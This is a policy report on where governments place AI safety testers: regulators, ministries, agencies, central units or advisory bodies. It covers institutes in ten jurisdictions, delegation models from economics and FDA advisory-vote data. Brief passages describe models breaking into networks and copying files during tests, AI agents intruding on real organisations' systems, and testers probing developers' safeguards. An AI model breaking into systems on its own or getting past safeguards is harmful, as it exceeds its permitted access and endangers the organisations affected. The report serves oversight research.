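# Where technical AI safety expertise should sit in government: regulators, ministries or central units

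## What are the options, and where do governments put their AI safety specialists now?

Government AI safety specialists are officials, or experts on loan from universities and companies, who know how to find out what an advanced AI system can do. Most study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models can write software or look for flaws in computer networks. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for this work in November 2023, around a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. At least eight other jurisdictions have followed, and governments have put their specialists in quite different parts of the state. The European Commission's specialists work in the office that enforces its AI law. Britain moved its institute in 2026 from a science ministry to the offices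 around the Prime Minister. The American testers belong to a standards agency, but some reportedly answer to the White House as well.

Governments that rearrange these bodies evidently think location matters. Nobody has yet directly measured how location affects AI specialists, so the evidence has to come from the institutes' short record and from older groups of government experts, such as economists, drug reviewers and aviation engineers. Interpreting this evidence requires agreed terms, because people who argue about whether testers are "independent" or "close to power" often mean different things by those words.

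### What the specialists do

Testing takes up most of the effort. The main American team is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

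This work takes skill, and the skills go out of date quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, explained one reason to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Older methods checked only the final answer, such as whether the system had booked the right flight. An AI agent, a program that carries out a long series of steps by itself, can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Only someone who reads through the steps will notice the mistake.

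A ministry with nobody who can do this has to take a developer's word for it. So the second task is to check safety claims. When a company reports that its safeguards will stop a model from helping with an attack, the specialists try to get round those safeguards. Specialists also draft technical rules. CAISI, for example, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In November 2026, it used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains by using AI. (SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

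AI safety specialists also brief ministers, and governments increasingly want them available when something goes wrong. Both jobs bring them closer to politics. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital and culture ministry on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that many of the details were still open, so this was not yet a working service.

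There are several arguments for governments to employ AI safety specialists even though private firms also test models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said in November 2026 that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Independence is also a problem, because a developer that hires an evaluation firm can limit its access or drop it, as the Associated Press noted. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) argue in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that agencies for particular sectors can deal with AI in their own fields, but that the most advanced models change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up.

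Civil servants have a real advantage in independence over hired firms, because they do not lose a contract by reporting bad news. But this argument for government testers is weaker where testing is voluntary, because a developer can refuse them just as it can refuse anyone else's. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing plays at all if officials also encourage the largest companies to set up or hire their own evaluators.

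### The five placements

A **regulator** is a public body with legal powers to demand information, set conditions, stop conduct or punish it. Its specialists run cases against companies or support the staff who do.

A **ministry**, called a department in Britain and the United States, prepares policy and law under a minister. It may have few powers over individual companies until a legislature grants it more.

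A **technical agency under a ministry** has its own head and scientific staff, and usually a narrower job, such as measurement or standards. It answers to a minister, who does not manage its daily work. NIST is an example.

A **central unit** reports to the head of government or the offices that support them, and works across ministries. An **advisory body** is a committee, institute or post that gives findings or recommendations but cannot make decisions.

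These categories overlap because the last, "advisory", describes what specialists are allowed to do, while the other four mostly describe where they sit. UK AISI, for example, is both a central unit and an advisory body, because it belongs to the centre of government and has no powers over developers. Much confusion in the debate comes from assuming that where specialists sit determines everything else about their role.

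### Host, reporting line, powers and publication

It helps to consider four features of each option separately. The host organisation employs and pays the specialists. The reporting line runs to whoever sets their priorities and receives their findings first. Legal powers determine what the specialists or their organisation can require a developer to do. The right to publish lets the specialists release findings without anyone else's consent.

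CAISI's host is still NIST, whose head also serves as CAISI's acting director, but its reporting line is less clear. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report by the news website The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials some six months earlier to co-manage the centre. The administration now planned, according to the report, to have three senior CAISI officials move to the White House and report to the same pair. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leadership nearer to where decisions about AI were made. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has announced a formal transfer, so one can safely say only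 that CAISI's working relationship no longer matches the organisation chart.

According to the same Associated Press article, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August 2026 why its public reports on particular AI systems had ceased. Yet NIST published the CAISI draft on uplift about two weeks after that article. The centre probably still issues general guidance on methods but no longer reports publicly on named models. If so, it has kept only the less sensitive part of its freedom to publish, because guidance on how to run a test doesn't embarrass a company the way a report that its model failed one can.

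### How to recognise influence

Four things that an outsider can in principle observe are better measures of specialists' influence than closeness to a president or prime minister: whether decision-makers consult them before a decision, whether decision-makers change a decision because of what they hear, whether a rule adopts a finding (for example, by making the specialists' test the legal one), and whether a developer alters a model after seeing the results. Consultation is the weakest of these, since a minister can ask for advice and then ignore it. Developers' changes to models happen mostly out of public view. CAISI describes its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", but its May 2026 announcement gives no example, so the claim is hard to check.

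A British case from late 2026 shows why the yardstick needs to be applied with care. On 29 November, UK AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham quoted them to a parliamentary committee as saying that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, a view they held while remaining "highly uncertain". His office published the letter that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that he cited the letter while calling for an international accord on AI at the G20 summit that Britain hosts in 2027.

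The dates don't support counting this as a decision that specialists changed. Burnham had already committed to putting AI at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in a speech at the United Nations in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, and the letter came two months later. The letter may have sharpened the principles he set out on 30 November, which included independent verification of AI development, and the institute may well have briefed him in private long before. Anyone can verify only that a head of government repeated his specialists' words in public within a day, including their caveat. That is unusual access, but it remains unclear whether it changed a decision.

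A related distinction comes from the economics of organisations. **Formal authority** is the legal or official right to take a decision, while **real authority** is effective control over what is decided. A minister who signs whatever her scientists put in front of her keeps her formal authority but gives away most of her real authority. Similarly, a regulator with sweeping powers but no testers of its own must rely on the developer's account of the model, which gives the developer control over a good part of the outcome.

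Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, divides decisions about AI models with dangerous cyber abilities among several American agencies. *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that several agencies develop a classified process for measuring those abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models have crossed it. The Director has the formal authority, but whoever chooses the tests and sets the threshold has already settled much of the decision.

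Both kinds of authority depend on the specialists having access to the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October, UK AISI was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, though Narayan conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Moving an institute to another part of the British government would not remove that reliance.

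### One test result under each placement

Suppose specialists receive a model a few weeks before its release and test a version without safeguards on a practice network modelled on a real company's. With no human guiding it, the model breaks in, moves from machine to machine and copies the files it was told to find. The developer will reply that the public version refuses such requests, and someone has to judge whether the refusals will hold up against determined attackers.

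If the specialists work in a regulator, the organisation that learns of the result can also act on it. It can demand the developer's test records and, if its statute covers models that are not yet on sale, set conditions on the release or block it. The developer may contest such an order but cannot lawfully ignore it. However, the regulator's leaders may dismiss the finding because they think one test on a stripped-down version would not stand up in court. Ministers might hear of the result late, or from a newspaper.

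In a ministry, the specialists' finding goes through policy officials, who summarise it for the minister and may leave it out. A minister who does see it can ignore it, or she can call the company's chief executive, warn the cyber agency and start work on a law. Unless a statute already gives her the power, she cannot stop a release that is due next week, so the developer can go ahead despite her objections.

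A technical agency adds a layer between the testers and the minister, since the agency's head chooses what to pass on. But its testers usually deal directly with the developer's engineers, and the quickest remedy, a repair before release, can happen without any politician hearing about it. The current US arrangements come closest to this placement, though the intelligence services also have a large role. A developer may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The NSA Director may then declare the model "covered", but little has to follow from that. The order expands voluntary oversight but stops short of licensing or preclearance, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

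The developer might not learn the full result, because officials have to share assessments with it only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadlines for a response and gives developers little means to challenge a designation. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House completed its testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The company in the example could therefore lawfully release its model on schedule, perhaps knowing only part of what the government had found.

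Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would change the answer by requiring developers to give the NSA access before an initial release or a substantial change. The review would take 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The outcome for the model in the example would then depend partly on whether the NSA had enough testers to finish in time.

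A central unit can tell the head of government about a finding first, perhaps within hours, and can bring together the cyber agency, the affected ministries and allied governments to discuss it. It still needs a statute, or the developer's goodwill, to delay the release. A prime minister will find it harder to ignore a finding that reached his own office, since he cannot later claim not to have known, but his staff are also well placed to suppress it. Critics of the American arrangement told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the President could bring the testers more prominence, and perhaps more money.

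An advisory body without any of these connections sends its report to its sponsor, and everyone who receives the report is free to ignore it. Its only means of pressure is publication, which, if allowed, lets legislators and the people who defend company networks learn of the danger along with the minister. Even then, it might withhold details of how the model broke in because attackers could use them. If it isn't allowed to publish, its specialists can only try to persuade the report's recipients to act.

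In all five cases, the law mainly determines whether the developer can ignore the finding. The host institution and the reporting line determine who hears it first and who could withhold it.

### Where ten governments have put the function

The table lists the main body in each jurisdiction. "Powers" means the body's own powers over developers, not those of the ministry above it. Dates in the last column refer to the arrangement described.

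| Jurisdiction and body | Host | Reporting line | Powers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Not spelled out in the July 2026 announcements; its directors write to the Prime Minister | None; voluntary agreements | November 2026 |
| United States: CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary through NIST; informally also the White House, according to press reports | None; voluntary agreements | November 2026 |
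| European Union: AI Office | European Commission | The Commission's digital policy directorate | Supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act | 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Economy ministry, with a steering role for the Cabinet Office | None | 2024 |
| France: INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | A network of existing public bodies | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, jointly with the economy ministry | None | 2025 |
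| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | The minister responsible for that department | None | 2024 |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | Nanyang Technological University | Works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority | None | 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | Science ministry | None; the ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | 2024 |
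| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, with universities as partners | Electronics and IT ministry | None | 2025 |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | The minister for industry | None | 2025 |

The entries for Japan, France, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, India and Australia show how each government first set up its institute, and later reshuffles may have moved some of them. The Canadian institute, at least, was still operating in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office announced a renewed partnership between it and UK AISI that may include staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

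Britain shows how fast such an entry can go out of date. UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the new Prime Minister broke that ministry up. According to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page, its duties were split between a business and science department, the digital and culture department, and the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other ministries. The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* places the institute in the Cabinet Office, although science policy went to the business department. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gave the location more exactly as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that also houses 10 Downing Street. Both announcements put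 the transfer in the future tense. The trade publication SC Media UK treats it as done, and the Cabinet Office's handling of the Canadian partnership also suggests that it is. UK AISI's own website still described it as part of the old ministry at the end of November, most likely because nobody had updated the page.

UK AISI shares the new office with an AI Taskforce, which promotes growth and the use of AI in public services. The Taskforce reports to the AI minister and to the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the Prime Minister. Neither announcement gives UK AISI a reporting line of its own. The public record doesn't show whose view would prevail if the institute's specialists, who look for dangers, disagreed with the Taskforce.

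Of the ten governments, only the European Union has put its specialists inside a body that can compel a developer to act. Specialists in the other nine can test AI systems, draft documents and issue warnings, so moving them to another part of government mostly changes whom they advise.

### What has changed since the first institutes

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with institutes of this kind and described the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three grew out of the same British initiative. They were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than for AI in general, and they had no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work, but they also did research, helped to develop standards, and acted as a link between governments, industry and researchers abroad.

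The others fitted less well. The EU AI Office did much of an institute's work, with an AI safety unit and a programme of model evaluations, but it was also a regulator with a far broader mandate. Singapore had repurposed an existing centre, Canada had given no public update on its plans, and France leaned towards innovation. Araujo and colleagues thought France might start a second wave focused more on AI's benefits, which could appeal to developing countries, and they saw signs of this in the Indian debate. They left China out of the count because its AI Safety Network appeared to have little government involvement.

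The institutes are still technical and governmental, but their mandate and names have changed. In February 2025 the British technology secretary told Parliament that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The United States also dropped "safety" from its centre's name. Intelligence and cyber agencies, especially the NSA, have started working in the same area. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the American administration was framing model safety as a matter of national security, to be handled with discretion and secrecy, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights were losing out.

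In 2024 Araujo and colleagues also reported worries that the institutes duplicated the work of standards bodies or were too close to the companies they tested. They did not list closeness to politicians among the main criticisms. That has since become a main criticism, at least in Washington, where CAISI has lost two directors since April 2026, one within days of being hired.

The lack of regulatory powers has been the institutes' most lasting trait, even after the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. The British and American institutes still depend on agreements that developers can decline. The EU has become a clearer exception since August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect.

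## When is it better to let specialists decide than to ask their advice?

Outside the European Union, governments mostly take advice from their AI safety specialists but leave the decisions to others. Economists have studied that choice since the early 1980s with formal models, which reduce a situation to a few people and what each of them wants and knows. Economists didn't design these models with AI testers in mind, but they used them to work out the conditions under which advice fails, and one can check whether a testing team meets those conditions.

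Most of them start from the problem that the specialist knows more than the superior but wants a somewhat different result. This need not be improper. People whose job is to elicit dangerous behaviour from AI systems will probably want more caution than a minister who also has to answer for jobs and investment.

### Why advice loses detail

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows the facts and sends a message to a decision-maker, who then acts. The expert can exaggerate without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check the message. Economists call this "cheap talk".

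Suppose a minister has to set the conditions for releasing a new AI system, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 1. The right level depends on how dangerous the system is, which the testers know and she doesn't. Before she hears from them, every level seems to her equally likely to be right. The testers want conditions stricter than she does by a fixed amount, b, and both sides know it. Her loss is the square of the gap between the level she sets and the level she would think right if she knew the danger, so one large mistake is worse for her than several small ones that add up to the same size.

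If the testers reported the exact level and the minister believed them, they would do better to add b to it. She knows this and would subtract b, so they would add more, and precise reports would soon mean nothing. A vague report can still inform her. Suppose b = 0.1 and the testers can say only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above it). The minister then chooses the middle of the range she is told, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". Testers who find that the right level is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so they don't mind which word they use. Below 0.3 they prefer the result of saying "low", and above it the result of saying "high", so they tell the truth, though imprecisely. "High" has to cover a wide range so that a false claim of "high" would lead to conditions too strict even for the testers.

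Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the expert in every equilibrium divides the scale into grades and in effect reports only the grade. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side could improve on alone. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

The number of grades depends on how far apart the two sides are. N grades are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. With b = 0.1, two grades give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so two is the limit. Once b reaches 0.25, even two grades are impossible and the testers' words carry no information at all. On this model, then, a testing team without powers can get a few broad ratings across to a minister who can't check them, and fewer as their priorities diverge from hers. (Real officials also use broad ratings because ministers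 are short of time, so a traffic-light scale is no proof of strategic behaviour.)

### What the minister loses by asking and by delegating

A minister who decides alone picks 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, about 0.083. With advice in N grades, her expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. If she lets the testers decide, they always choose their own target, which is b away from hers, so her loss is b².

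She can also let them decide up to a ceiling. Liang, in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, retells the Sobel and Crawford model with a minister and her officials, and shows that the best ceiling is 1−b, as long as b is no more than one half. The ceiling goes at the strict end because that is the direction in which the testers lean. It reduces the minister's loss to b²(1−4b/3). The formulas give these expected losses:

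| Testers' lean (b) | Minister decides alone | Minister takes advice | Testers decide | Testers decide up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 (three grades) | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 (two grades) | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 (two grades) | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 (advice is worthless) | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

In the first three rows, the minister loses less by delegating than by asking for advice. In this standard case, that is true whenever advice carries any information, because the formula's second term is then at least b², the whole loss from delegation. It equals b² with two grades and grows with more. The first term, the loss from vagueness, adds to this.

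When b = 0.3, the testers can't tell her anything credible, but letting them decide freely would be worse than guessing. The two options are equally good when b is about 0.29, the square root of 1/12.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2000; journal version 2002) extends the comparison beyond this example. Its general result is that a superior does better by delegating a decision than by keeping it and asking for advice, provided that the conflict of aims is small compared with her uncertainty about the facts. She loses some control by delegating and some information by asking for advice, and as the conflict shrinks, the loss from delegating falls faster. In the table, the minister's loss from asking for advice is about one and a half times her loss from delegating when b = 0.2, and more than six times when b = 0.05. In this model, a minister should therefore give powers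 to the testers she trusts, rather than only ask their advice.

The result holds only if both sides know how far apart their goals are, the minister cannot verify what the expert tells her, and she cannot take the decision back. If she tells her testers they may decide but can still overrule them, they are only advisers. A promise not to overrule them is more credible in a statute than in an instruction, which is an argument for giving such powers to a regulator rather than to a unit inside the minister's own office.

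Finally, the minister must be able to deal with the experts directly. Liang puts a senior official between them and finds that the minister can still get her best result only if the official's leanings lie between hers and the experts'. Suppose the testers lean towards strictness by 0.1 and the official leans equally far towards leniency. He will stop them from going above 0.7, where she would have allowed 0.9, and her expected loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0153. For some combinations of leanings, the minister does better to keep the decision and hear the experts' message through the official than to delegate. Ministries and technical agencies usually have such officials above their testers, so the case for giving the testers powers depends partly on who those officials are.

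Some decisions, such as whether to block a release, are yes-or-no. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and can either act on it or hand such a decision to an agent with private information. Delegation is best if and only if she would make the same choice as the agent if she knew what he knows. Vague advice does much less harm in such cases, since a minister who would agree with her testers on the full facts needs only a yes or no from them. Giving specialists the power to decide would add most where the decision is a matter of degree, such as how long to delay a release or which safeguards to require.

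### When the minister can check the evidence

In the cheap-talk model, nobody can verify anything, so it describes a good laboratory poorly. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts the model with a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Withholding a result is hard. Suppose the minister knows that her testers have finished a test and that they lean towards strictness. If they show her nothing, she will infer that the result was mild, because they would have been glad to show her an alarming one. Testers with a moderately worrying result don't want her to draw that conclusion, so they show it. She will then take silence to mean something milder still, which gives testers with a slightly less worrying result a reason to show theirs too. This continues until silence can only mean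 the mildest result of all. The minister then knows everything the testers know and still makes the decision herself, so her loss falls to zero, which is better than delegation can offer.

A test of an AI system has some of the properties this argument requires. If a system broke into a practice network and copied files, the logs record each step, and a second team can repeat the test, but only if the developer gives it access to the same version of the system. A negative result is harder to verify than a positive one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. The reasoning from silence works only for people who know that a test took place, which excludes most legislators and the public when testing is secret.

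No second team can rerun the last step, which is judging what conditions on release are right given the result, so the cheap-talk model still applies to that part of the advice. An advisory team should therefore have the most influence when it reports measurements that someone else could repeat, and the least when it asks a minister to trust its overall impression. A right to publish and a second laboratory able to check its work would partly make up for a team's lack of powers. Such checks also help a team that has powers, because they show outsiders whether it is using those powers well.

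The same reasoning applies to developers, in the opposite direction. A developer wants lenient treatment, so a sceptical official should assume the worst about any test result the developer withholds. The official can do this only if they know which tests the developer has run. A government with its own specialists can at least say which tests a careful developer would have run by that stage, and ask for them.

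### Why a busy minister signs what her testers propose

So far the expert has known the facts from the start. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, assume instead that the superior and her expert subordinate both have to work to learn the facts, and that either may fail. If the superior learns them, she chooses the option she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because picking an option blindly could turn out very badly and his will probably suit her well enough. He then has real authority over the decision, although she keeps the formal authority.

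Suppose, for illustration, that the minister has time to learn the facts in one case in ten and that the testers establish them in eight in ten, independently of each other. In 72% of cases the testers know the facts and she doesn't, so their proposal goes through. In 8% both know the facts, and she can overrule the testers on the merits. In the remaining 20% the testers have nothing to propose. A law that transferred the decision to the testers would directly change the outcome only within the 8%, because formal authority matters only when both sides know the facts.

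On this account, a testing team without powers can have considerable real authority if its minister is busy and broadly shares its aims. Urgency adds to that authority because a superior with less time before a decision investigates less thoroughly, and AI testers often report only weeks before a release. A superior may also build a reputation for intervening only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed organisation keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded, since a boss with spare time can't credibly promise not to interfere.

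A subordinate with more than one superior may gain freedom by playing them off against each other, or lose it if one vetoes what another would have approved. CAISI may be in this position now, if press reports that it answers to both the Commerce Department and the White House are right.

Formal powers matter in this model mainly because they affect how hard people work. Subordinates who expect a well-informed boss to overrule them gain less from learning the facts, so they put in less effort. If she gives up the right to overrule them, they work harder and she checks less. How much harder they work depends on how attentive she was before. Suppose that her favourite option is worth 80% as much to the testers as their own, and hold her effort constant. If she learns the facts in one case in ten, the testers get 90% of the full benefit of learning the facts without formal powers and 92% with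 them. If she learns the facts in half the cases, the figures are 50% and 60%. Formal powers would therefore raise a team's effort only slightly if its minister hardly looks at its work, and more if it has a hands-on superior, as a team at the centre of government might.

Whether testers have the power to decide also affects what information they share. A subordinate whose aims differ sharply from a superior's may withhold leads that would help the superior investigate, since a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule the subordinate. An independent agent doesn't have this worry, at least in the basic version of the model. If the two sides largely agree, subordination may instead encourage communication, because an independent expert who already knows the answer has little reason to make the effort to explain it.

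In an arrangement between the two extremes, the subordinate can act without prior approval and the superior can stop him afterwards, at some disadvantage to herself. Aghion and Tirole compare this to the impeachment of a president. An AI regulator would have similar authority if it could delay a release on its own and the minister could publicly override it. The minister would do so only when she thought the regulator's mistake was serious enough to justify the embarrassment.

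Aghion and Tirole support their theory with anecdotes from companies such as General Motors, and they accept that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest looking at whom people try to win over. For AI testing, an observer could check whether developers court the testing team or go straight to its minister.

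### Do powers make officials learn more?

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why an official would become an expert. In their two-period model, an official can put effort into learning about a field of policy, and can later try to stay in government or leave for a better-paid job. Officials are either "zealots", who care about policy for its own sake, or "slackers", who care only about material rewards. A legislature cannot tell them apart or pay a bonus for expertise, so it can only decide how much discretion to give the official.

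Slackers never acquire expertise and always leave. Zealots acquire it and try to stay if they can expect a reasonably secure job and enough discretion to use what they know. Discretion is a reward that only people with strong views about policy value, so the legislature must choose between experts who lean one way and no experts. The disinterested official of civil service tradition, who applies deep knowledge to whatever elected politicians want, appears only when officials and politicians happen to want the same thing.

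The prediction for an AI team is that, if officials have powers and secure posts, those who stay will know a great deal and hold firm views about AI risk. Without powers and security, officials will learn little that is useful only in government, and will leave. Gailmard and Patty also find that the legislature does best to give up on expertise when tenure is very insecure, expertise is very hard to acquire, outside pay is far above the government wage, or officials and politicians want very different things. The last condition matters because, if nearly all officials are zealots, each can leave and trust a successor to do the hard work of learning. Testers on short secondments who have offers from AI developers come close to meeting two of these conditions.

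This theory applies only to knowledge that is worth more inside government than outside. Companies also value skill at probing an AI system, so the labour market already rewards people for acquiring it. Knowing how to turn a test result into an order that survives a court challenge, or how to compare it with secret intelligence about attackers, is worth more inside government. Gailmard and Patty show that their results hold even if only part of an expert's knowledge loses its value when he leaves. We can probably learn little from the model about whether a government can find people able to test AI systems, and rather more about whether those people will bother to learn the government's side of the job.

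*Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) describes a drawback of letting experts decide. In the paper's model, an expert chooses what to study, and some facts matter mainly to him while others matter mainly to the decision-maker. He studies only what serves his own interests if he has the power to decide, but he also studies her concerns if he has to persuade her. Similarly, a testing team with the power to decide might study how an AI system could help an attacker but not how a delay would harm the hospitals waiting to use it. A team that had to persuade a minister would need to study both.

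Gailmard and Patty study whether officials learn at all, and Deimen and Szalay study what they choose to learn, so both could be right about the same team. Which effect matters more probably depends on the decision. If the testers decide only whether a system exceeds a fixed threshold for cyber abilities, the minister's other concerns are barely relevant, and it does little harm if the testers ignore them. If they decide whether the benefits of a release justify its dangers, it would be a serious problem if they had learned too narrowly.

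### What the models leave out

The table measures losses against the minister's aims, which may differ from the public's. If she wants to spare a favoured company embarrassment, for example, a rule that gives her a larger loss could serve the public better. Voters also cannot remove specialists as they can a minister, so letting specialists decide how much risk the public should bear may be wrong even if their decision would be closer to the minister's wishes than her own guess would be. A legislature can avoid part of this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and leaving only the measurement to specialists.

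The standard case assumes an expert who never makes mistakes. Real experts do, but this weakens the argument for delegation only in some situations. If the minister knows nothing about the system except what the testers tell her, an inaccurate test adds the same amount to her loss whether they advise or decide. Error becomes a reason for her to keep the decision if the testers overrate their own accuracy, or if she has other good sources, such as a second laboratory. Aghion and Tirole similarly find that a superior who is already very well informed about a matter should keep control of it.

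For AI, the most serious omission from these models is probably pressure from companies. The superior in the models can learn from only one person, but a minister also hears from developers, who know their own systems better than anyone. A minister too busy to investigate may approve whatever proposal she is given, which could be the developer's. Giving testers the power to decide would stop companies from bypassing them, but it would also give companies a reason to lobby them.

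Suppose that lobbying, or the hope of a job, moved a team's leanings from 0.1 towards strictness to 0.3 towards leniency. If the team made the decision, the minister's expected loss would rise from 0.010 to 0.090, which is more than the 0.083 she would expect to lose by deciding alone. She might also not notice the change, which would break the condition that both sides know how far apart they are. An advisory team that had drifted equally far would do her less harm, whether or not she noticed. If she didn't notice and went on reading "low" and "high" as before, the team would say "low" whenever the right level was below 0.7, and her expected loss would be about 0.071. If she noticed and stopped listening, she would be deciding alone, with an expected loss of 0.083.

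## How often do governments follow specialists who can only advise?

In some fields governments nearly always follow specialists who can only advise, and in others they rarely do. The clearest record comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold. Before deciding, it can put questions to an advisory committee of mostly outside experts, who usually answer by voting. The vote doesn't bind the agency, whose own reviewers have already studied the application. Votes and decisions are both public, so researchers can compare them.

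### The FDA and its committees

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings about human drugs from 2010 to 2021. It matches 298 votes with a later FDA decision, and the FDA acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%. An earlier paper, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22% of those cases, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

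The two studies seem to contradict each other about the direction of the disagreements. In the earlier one, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in three quarters of them. In the later one, it more often approved a drug that the committee had voted against. Most of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited before checking what the FDA had done, as the figures for new drugs from Daval and colleagues show:

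| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced.)

After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 of them (73%) the FDA had held back a drug that the committee supported. The share was almost the same in the earlier study, which also stopped checking after a year. By November 2022 most of those drugs had reached the market. There were then 25 disagreements, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug that the committee opposed. Half of the approvals that followed a negative vote took 700 days or more. New trial results may have come in by then, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the FDA seldom called the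 committee back to look at the new evidence.

Not all of the 88% agreement is evidence of deference, because some would occur by chance. The committees voted for 71% of the new drugs in the later count, and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time. The rest of the agreement may come from persuasion, or from two groups of trained people reaching the same view from the same trial results. Separating these explanations would require knowing what the FDA would have decided without a committee meeting.

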